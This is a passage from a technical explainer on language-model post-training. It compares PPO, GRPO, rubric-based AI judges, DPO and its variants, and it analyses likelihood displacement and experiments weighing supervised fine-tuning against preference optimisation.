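SFT's equal weights also waste effort, according to *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026), because an answer the model has mastered gets the same coefficient as one it can't yet produce. The coefficients are equal, but the gradient they multiply shrinks towards zero as the answer's probability approaches 1, so mastered examples matter less than the coefficients suggest.

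### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, takes a few update steps on each batch of answers. It stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved by a set fraction in the desired direction. A value model predicts the reward still to come at each token, and this prediction serves as the baseline. PPO therefore involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

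Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

That division partly undoes one benefit of using a reward. In a group of two A answers and two B answers, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. If C answers replace the B answers, the rewards are 2, 2, −1 and −1, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. GRPO then penalises the invented fact no more than the padding. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division and so keeps the difference. However, it gives less weight to hard questions on which only one or two answers in a group succeed, and those may be among the most useful.

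### AI judges and written criteria

The objective does not require the reward to come from people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias.

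Bias in the labels is a harder problem for a reward model than random error. If random mistakes flipped a tenth of the labels, A would still beat C in 86 per cent of comparisons instead of 95, and the model would still score A above C. A judge that consistently favoured padding would put B above A, and more labels from the same judge would only reinforce the error.

One way to guide an AI judge is to give it written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and a principle from a list called a constitution, then picks the better answer. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human ones. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on an open model, describes a more recent method for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. A language model serves as the reward model, comparing each answer with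 a fixed reference answer and deducting points for excessive length. The developer trained this judge on preference pairs with a loss similar to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Since 2025, developers have also widely used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which applies to every prompt, from a rubric written for one prompt. Lambert gives an example rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include writing clearly and leaving out irrelevant detail. A judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. According to Shan and Shao, the training objective is usually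 the same as in RLHF, the expected reward minus a KL penalty.

The reward depends heavily on how the criteria are weighted. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights them equally, so the reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets. Suppose the rubric for the running example asks whether the answer addresses the question, avoids invented claims and avoids padding. A meets all three criteria. B fails only on padding and C, if it is otherwise concise, fails only on invention. Both therefore score two thirds, so the reward again penalises a false claim no more than wordiness.

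*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues that factual correctness must outweigh style, and recommends negative criteria for common or serious errors. If avoiding invention counts three times as much as each of the other two criteria, A, B and C score 1, 0.8 and 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$, these scores give the same ideal policy as the rewards of 2, 1 and −1 did with $\beta=0.5$, because rewards affect the policy only through their differences divided by $\beta$.

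Checking every criterion for every sampled answer can take a lot of compute, which small judges can reduce. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose verdicts are read from its internal activity instead of written out. GRPO with this judge raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts brought the policy to only 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

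*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run with about seven expert-written criteria per prompt, where judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the answers became a third shorter, so the policy hadn't simply learned to write more. But the average training score peaked in the third epoch and then fell. A check with a different judge also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was specific to the judge used in training.

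A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, but it rewards only what its author thought to include. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues that rubrics written from one point of view miss important criteria, and proposes having a language model write criteria in several roles and pooling them. This should catch more omissions, but if the same model plays every role, the roles may still miss some of the same things.

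## Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same penalised objective as RLHF, but it trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula for the ideal policy under a given reward can be rearranged to give the reward that any policy implies. A developer can therefore train the policy as if it were the reward model.

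### Solving for the reward

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The first term contains a log-ratio, which is positive when the ideal policy gives the answer more often than the reference model does. The second term contains $Z(x)$, and nobody can calculate it. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the second term cancels.

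In the running example at $\beta=1$, the ideal policy gives A 80.6 per cent of the time instead of 50, and C 1.6 per cent instead of 20. The log-ratios are 0.48 for A and −2.52 for C. Adding $\ln Z=1.52$ to each recovers the original rewards of 2 and −1, but doesn't change the difference between the two values, which is 3.

DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one and makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

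$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta d_c-\beta d_r\big),\qquad d=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so this is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that score the implicit reward. With a perfectly fitted reward model and perfect optimisation, RLHF would end with the same policy as DPO. The DPO loss needs only the probabilities of two existing answers under the policy and the reference model, and Lambert notes that developers can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts.

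### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +0.5 and the rejected answer has one of −1.0. The chosen answer is then 1.65 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. At $\beta=0.1$ the margin between their implicit rewards is $0.1\times(0.5+1.0)=0.15$, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.15)\approx 0.62$. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

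With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front of the bracket sets the strength of this push. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.46 for the pair above. It would be 0.95 if the rejected answer's implicit reward were 3 higher than the chosen answer's, and 0.05 if it were 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

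SFT on the chosen answer alone would keep only the first half of the bracket, with a weight of 1. The rise of 0.5 would lower the loss regardless of what happened to the rejected answer, and training would keep raising the chosen answer's probability until it reached 1.

SFT on chosen answers does use the labels, because they determine which answers the model copies. If a developer drew pairs of different answers from the policy that perfect SFT produces, and judges followed the Bradley-Terry percentages, the winner would be A in 66 per cent of pairs, B in 30 per cent and C in 4 per cent. A model that imitated the winners would reproduce those proportions, including the cases where judges mistakenly chose C over a better answer. With the same labels, the target for DPO at $\beta=1$ would be 80.6 per cent A, 17.8 per cent B and 1.6 per cent C.

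### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5.0 for the chosen answer and −6.5 for the rejected one also give a loss of 0.62, although the chosen answer is now less than one per cent as likely as it was at the start of training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss is also falling.

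Training on one pair can lower the chosen answer's probability because a language model's answers share parameters. Pushing the rejected answer down can also push down a chosen answer that is similar to it. If every answer had its own adjustable number, training would raise the chosen answer's number and lower the rejected answer's, so the chosen answer would gain probability.

Razin and colleagues showed this with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

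They attribute this to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. In a simplified example, three tokens sit on a scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. The update moves the model in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is −1 on this scale, and changes each token's score by its position times that direction. The score for "Never" falls by 3, the score for "No" falls by 2 and the score for "Yes" rises by 2. The update therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

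For longer answers, the team derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is $\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers' probabilities rose at low scores and fell at high scores, with larger falls at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

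Displacement does no harm when the probability moves to equally good answers, but it can also make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of answers sampled from each model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely in order to favour another, and compliant answers became more likely.

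It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few answers are correct in these tasks, so displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one. However, in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) applied DPO to four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with pairs built from school mathematics problems, and the test score rose at every size.

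Some reports of displacement also need careful reading. *ACPO* (2026) tracked a DPO run on a model that handles images and text. It reports that the chosen answers' implicit reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. Because +2 is positive, the chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model. They had lost part of an earlier gain, which is milder than what happened to the refusals.

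### Labels that override the penalty

DPO has no separate KL penalty. The reference model enters the loss only through the log-ratios, and $\beta$ is meant to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that $\beta$ fails to do this when the labels are unanimous.

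If 100 judges compare A with B and 73 choose A, the total loss is lowest at a margin of about 1. A larger margin would raise the loss on the 27 dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other 73. Most datasets have only one label per pair, though, so a preference that four in five people share can look the same as one that everybody shares. With a single label, widening the margin always lowers the loss a little, so no finite margin minimises it. In theory, the best policy therefore never gives the rejected answer, however large $\beta$ is.

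In theory, the same problem applies to a reward model, but developers stop its training early and regularise it, so its scores stay moderate and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection by dropping the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap between the two log-ratios a fixed target:

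$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(d_c-d_r-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. At $\tau=0.1$ the target gap is 5, so the loss would still widen the gap of 1.5 in the pair worked through above. If the gap exceeds 5, the loss narrows it. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and judges always prefer the first. DPO moves towards giving the first answer every time at any value of $\beta$. IPO settles at giving it 62 per cent of the time when $\tau=1$ and 99 per cent when $\tau=0.1$.

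The evidence in that paper comes from toy problems with up to four answers, trained for up to 18,000 steps. Real DPO runs are usually short, and the weight on a pair shrinks to 0.007 when its margin reaches 5. A language model also has to fit similar pairs with opposite labels using the same parameters, which is somewhat like having several judges. The loss sets no limit on the gap, but how far a given run widens it depends on the data and on when training stops.

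IPO does not prevent displacement, because it also constrains only the gap between the two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both answers can drift away from the reference model together, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO. A fixed target also does not prevent a model from memorising its training texts, as Pappu and colleagues' IPO models did.

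### Pairs the model would not write

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the reference model generates the pairs, so at the start of training the pairs resemble what the policy writes. The researchers also expected developers to reuse public datasets, whose answers often come from other models. For that case they suggest running SFT on the chosen answers first, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data.

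Either way, the pairs stay the same while the policy changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that DPO therefore depends on the quality and coverage of its dataset. If the policy develops a new fault during training, no pair contains it, so the loss doesn't penalise it. In RLHF, the reward model would at least score the new answers, though perhaps inaccurately.

Pairs from other models can also waste training. If the policy would give a rejected answer once in a billion attempts, DPO can still lower the loss by making that answer a thousand times rarer, but users won't notice the difference. The update may also do harm. Lowering a token's probability raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely one gains most. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this a "squeezing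 effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly everything else to the model's most confident answer.

### Which remedies hold up

The simplest fix for displacement is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on 549 pairs with eight random seeds. The loss averaged log-probability over tokens so that long answers would not dominate.

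The added term seems to have worked as intended, because the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before. Over 96 per cent of the margin's growth came from making the rejected answers less likely. By the end, the typical token in a rejected answer had become about a million times less likely, at least in the compressed 4-bit form of the model used for training. With uncompressed weights, the margin was less than half as large.

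Accuracy on other tasks fell by uneven amounts: 0.55 points for extracting details from financial filings, 3.5 for writing tool calls, and 30 for sorting queries into five categories. Yuan suspects a clash of formats, because the sorting task required only a label, while most of the chosen answers in training were around 200 words of prose. The preference pairs didn't cover extraction either, but its test items shared many companies and filing sections with them. Yuan didn't run a version without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether the losses would have been larger without it, but the results show that keeping the chosen answers likely is not enough to protect all other abilities.

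Razin and colleagues compared remedies. Adding an SFT term stopped the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate further. This favours fixing the data over fixing the loss, at least when a model's own answers are as similar as two refusals. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead looks for the mathematical conditions under which a DPO-like loss avoids the problem.

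Two well-known variants drop the reference model. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, trains on the SFT loss plus a penalty when the rejected answer's odds come too close to the chosen answer's. *GPO* (2025) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\ln p_c-\lambda\ln\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}-\ln\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right),$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the policy's probabilities for the two answers and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the chosen answer to win by a set amount $\gamma$:

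$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference model, which adds another setting to tune. Both variants save memory, but SimPO also drops the only part of the DPO loss that refers to the model's starting point.

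Li's study is the best controlled test of such changes. It compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same data and code, with five runs each. DPO averaged 49.8 per cent on the mathematics test. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2.

That doesn't prove the variants are all equivalent. Five runs is a small sample, and ORPO's four-point lead may be real. Plain SFT also beat DPO at this size, so ORPO's lead may come from the SFT loss it includes. SimPO's poor result may partly reflect its demanding settings. With Li's $\beta$ of 0.1 and $\gamma$ of 0.5, an answer meets the target only when its average token is about 150 times as likely as the other answer's.

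At 7 billion parameters the order reversed. SimPO scored 85.8 per cent, DPO 83.9, IPO 81.4 and SFT 76.4. Formatting explains much of the spread. When the scoring software extracted answers more leniently, SimPO's score fell to about 80.9 and SFT's rose to about 80.3. A flaw in the training code also made repeated runs identical, so the small differences at this size are weak evidence. Even so, a developer who chose a variant by testing a small model could easily choose the wrong one for a larger one.

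The last remedy is to change the pairs. Online DPO samples new answers from the current policy during training and has a judge label them. This addresses the problem of stale data, but it does not prevent displacement. In the refusal experiment, the models generated the answers in the pairs themselves, which is why so many pairs contained two refusals.

Lambert reports that work around Tülu 3 in 2024 found it important to include answers from the model being trained. But in 2025 two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The theory behind this, called delta learning, is that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which models produced them. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that distinct pairs are safer. Lambert judges that the choice of algorithm matters far less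 than the data and the starting model, and Li's results mostly support this.

### Is SFT reward learning too?

If every policy implies a reward, so does a policy trained only with SFT. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that SFT is a special case of the reward learning that DPO does.

They start from an imitator that tries to match the demonstrators while staying near the base model:

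$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,P)+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$P$ stands for the demonstrators' behaviour, and $D_f$ is any of a family of measures of distance between distributions. A known result turns this into a search for a reward under which the demonstrations do well compared with the best policy for that reward. The best policy has the same exact solution as in RLHF, so Wang and colleagues replace the reward with a log-ratio, as in DPO. If $D_f$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, what remains is

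$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\beta\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant},$$

which is the SFT objective.

The result depends on that choice of distance, on using a KL penalty instead of the more usual entropy term, and on assuming that the starting model is already optimal for some initial reward. The last assumption is easy to satisfy, since every policy is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratios. The choice of distance is more restrictive, because the algebra for total variation is exact only for rewards between −½ and ½, and nothing in SFT keeps log-ratios in that range.

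An implicit reward is also not a measure of quality. Suppose the base model gives answers A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and perfect SFT changes these to 50, 30 and 20. At $\beta=1$ the implicit rewards are −0.18, 0 and +0.69. C, the answer with the invented fact, scores highest only because the demonstrators gave it more often than the base model did. DPO's implicit reward has the same form, but it comes from labels that compare C with better answers rather than from demonstrations.

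In this derivation, the reference model's part of the SFT objective is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and nothing keeps SFT near the base model. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a lower SFT learning rate. They cut it to a quarter of its usual value for Llama 3 8B and a twentieth for Mistral 7B, then ran DPO as before. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers to chat prompts, the length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent for Llama and from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent for Mistral.

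This is weak support for the theory, because smaller steps could help for many reasons. The gains also weren't universal. When SimPO followed SFT with smaller steps, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, fell from 22.6 to 14.9 per cent. The team also tried two SFT losses derived from other distances, which keep a pull towards the base model. For both models, these produced slightly lower AlpacaEval scores after SFT and slightly higher ones after DPO. The SFT model that gives the best answers may therefore not be the best starting point for DPO.

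## Experiments comparing imitation with preference optimisation

The example with answers A, B and C shows what perfect training would do. Several teams have trained real models with both methods and compared the results. In most of these experiments, the preference-trained model is the SFT model after another stage of training, which uses more data and often many more hours of human work. When it performs better, the extra stage has helped, but the same effort put into better demonstrations might have helped as much.

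### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one the poster had written. Labellers preferred the model's summary 61 per cent of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, and 43 per cent of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model earned the top overall mark for 45 per cent of its summaries, about twice the rate of a supervised model or the posters. It improved most in coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

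The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which makes coverage easier. To adjust for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicts a labeller's choice from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. At equal lengths, labellers would still prefer the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' about 65 per cent of the time, about 5 points less than without the adjustment. Length explained about a third of the feedback model's lead over the supervised model.

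The labels also show how well each training objective predicts human judgement. On pairs of summaries sampled from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model scored the labeller's preferred summary higher 70 per cent of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other. The supervised model's own log-probability, which SFT raises for the demonstrations, was higher for the preferred summary only 54 per cent of the time. Length is again part of the reason, because every extra token lowers a summary's total probability. The longer summary had the higher log-probability in only 26 per cent of pairs, while labellers preferred it in 57 per cent.

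The team then had the models summarise news articles, and labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7. All four models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with example summaries in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |

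Training this model to imitate Reddit summaries did not improve its news summaries, but training it with feedback on Reddit summaries made them nearly as good as those of a model trained on news. Longer summaries tended to score higher, by 0.38 points per extra 100 characters for the supervised model and 0.87 for the feedback model. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the supervised model's, which could account for between a fifth and a half of its lead.

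Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a larger weakness in the experiment. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, while the feedback came from labellers whom the researchers had trained and supervised for thousands of hours. A fair test would have paid those labellers to write demonstrations for the same number of hours, which the team considered too expensive. At the speeds that Wu and colleagues measured on passages from novels, labellers could have written about 18,000 summaries in the time needed for 64,832 comparisons. The result therefore shows only that training on careful feedback works better than training on carelessly written demonstrations.

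### InstructGPT against its own supervised model

The best-known InstructGPT results are comparisons with GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with their 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4 per cent of the time. Two labellers agreed on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, so even a model that was better on every prompt would have lost a fair number.

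Replacing poorly matched demonstrations with suitable ones raised the win rate about as much as adding RLHF did. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won 29.8 per cent of the time, and the T0 model 26.8 per cent, against a model fine-tuned on 13,000 demonstrations from customers' and labellers' prompts.

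These win rates are rough, with margins of error of a few points, and results from separate comparisons can be inconsistent. For example, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it beat the SFT model, even though labellers generally rated the SFT model above the prompted GPT-3.

The judges were the same team of about 40 contractors who had written demonstrations and ranked answers for training, so InstructGPT had been trained to suit its judges' tastes. However, labellers who had contributed no training data ranked the models similarly. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. The labellers' instructions also differed,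 putting helpfulness first for the training rankings and truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. These checks and the change in instructions make it unlikely that InstructGPT won mainly by matching its judges' particular tastes.

The unequal amount of human work is a more serious problem. The comparison data covered more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations, and labellers ranked several answers to each. As in the Reddit study, no supervised model was trained with an equal amount of human work.

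InstructGPT also did worse than the SFT models on some measures. The SFT models invented fewer facts when the answer should have come from a text in the prompt. When labellers rated continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the SFT model's were the least toxic. But they also fitted the prompts worst and labellers liked them least, so the researchers suspected that many were very short or degenerate.

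### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF keeps its advantage on prompts unlike those in training. It compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling using LLaMA 7B. Best-of-16 draws 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward score, so it uses the reward model without reinforcement learning.

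For summarisation, the researchers trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they took models that another group had trained and tested them on three sets of prompts. One set came from the same process as the training prompts, and another, AlpacaEval, came from various public datasets. The third and hardest set contained requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

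RLHF beat SFT on every test set. Best-of-16 also beat SFT on every set, and it beat RLHF at summarisation but not at following instructions. Generalisation is a separate measure of how much a model's score falls when the prompts change. In summarisation, all three methods' scores fell by about the same amount when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. Their scores also fell by similar amounts on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. RLHF held up clearly better only on the multi-step requests. Most of the study's evidence therefore shows that RLHF scores higher both before and after the prompts change, although the study is often cited as showing that RLHF generalises better.

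A small check with human judges makes the summarisation results less certain. It covered 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles, with two people judging each summary. On the news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries better than the reference 24 per cent of the time and the SFT summaries only 8 per cent, but the human judges put both at 30 per cent. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 put both at 40 per cent, while the human judges put RLHF at 48 and SFT at 40. With so few examples, chance could easily hide a real difference, but the check does not confirm the advantage for RLHF on news that appeared in GPT-4's ratings.

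RLHF also made the model's summaries more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. RLHF summaries of the same post shared more wording and were closer in meaning than SFT summaries, though they contradicted each other about as often. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 sampling, which also uses a reward model, did not reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so using a reward model can't be the whole cause of that reduction.

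RLHF should reduce variety somewhat. In the example with answers A, B and C, two answers drawn from the SFT policy differ 62 per cent of the time. Two drawn from the ideal RLHF policy at $\beta=0.5$ differ only 14 per cent of the time, mostly because the policy has nearly stopped giving the padded answer and the invented fact. A measure of variety can't distinguish that improvement from the loss of a good alternative.

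When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, the summaries of each post became even less varied and their quality fell. The theory doesn't explain this, because a stronger penalty should keep the policy nearer to the SFT model and so preserve more variety. The team measured variety mainly on short summaries, and early tests on instruction-following answers showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

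### The same weak answers, used in two ways

The cleanest comparison gives both methods the same text. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, filtered UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, to remove all answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, so that even the chosen answers came from models weaker than the ones they planned to train. They then trained two Llama models, either by fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone or by using DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and following instructions.

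| Model | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made the models more like the weaker models that had written the answers, because it trains a model to imitate its data. The 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9 to 8.9 per cent. DPO raised it to 26.3 per cent using the same chosen answers, because it also used the worse answer in each pair, training the model to make that answer less likely relative to the chosen one.

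In another test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers itself and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, so no chosen answer could be better than what the larger model already produced. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. When the team reversed the labels, so that the weaker model's answers counted as chosen, DPO lowered the average to 63.2. The gain therefore depended on which answers were preferred, and not just on running DPO.

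The damage from SFT is much larger than the gains from DPO, which were 0.4 and 0.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. These gains could partly be noise, although they appear in both experiments and the smaller model gained 1.2 points. The experiment also doesn't compare the two methods at their best, because someone who wanted a better model wouldn't normally fine-tune it on answers from a worse one. The Llama models had already been through post-training, which SFT on weak answers could undo, while DPO's reference model gives some protection against that.

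### Eighty-one headings

Geng and colleagues also ran a toy version of the experiment that measured quality by the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
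| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings brought the model's number of headings down towards three. None of the answers used in DPO had more than three headings, yet DPO led the model to turn nearly every word into a heading. The preference pairs trained it to favour more headings but didn't indicate how many were enough.

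A rough calculation shows how little fitting such an overshoot needs. Suppose the number of headings in the original model's answers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with mean $\mu=5.9$. Suppose also that training multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{\lambda}$ for each heading it contains. The new counts then follow a Poisson distribution too, with mean

$$\mu'=\mu\,e^{\lambda}.$$

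To reach 81.1, $e^{\lambda}$ has to be 13.7, so $\lambda$ is about 2.6. For a pair with three headings against two, the gap between the log-ratios is then also 2.6. At $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward margin is only 0.26. The DPO loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57, and its gradient still has 87 per cent of its initial strength. On these assumptions, a model could write 81 headings per answer and still be far from fitting its pairs closely.

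This ability to go beyond the data is why DPO could improve a model using answers worse than its own. But it went only slightly beyond the data on the tests of general ability, while the number of headings rose fourteenfold. A model can always add another heading, but learning which of two weak solutions to a mathematics problem is preferred doesn't give it the knowledge to write a better one. DPO is therefore likely to overshoot most in features that are easy to produce, such as formatting, length and tone. If the chosen answers in a dataset are usually a little longer than the rejected ones, DPO may make the model's answers much longer than either.

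SFT can also overshoot. A model trained on answers with nine headings wrote 24.6 on average, where perfect imitation would have produced nine. One possible explanation is exposure bias. Once the model has written many headings in its own answer, it may continue the pattern.

### Gains at each stage of an open recipe

Few developers publish a model's scores after each stage of training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports them for its 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows the scores in per cent.

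| Test | SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
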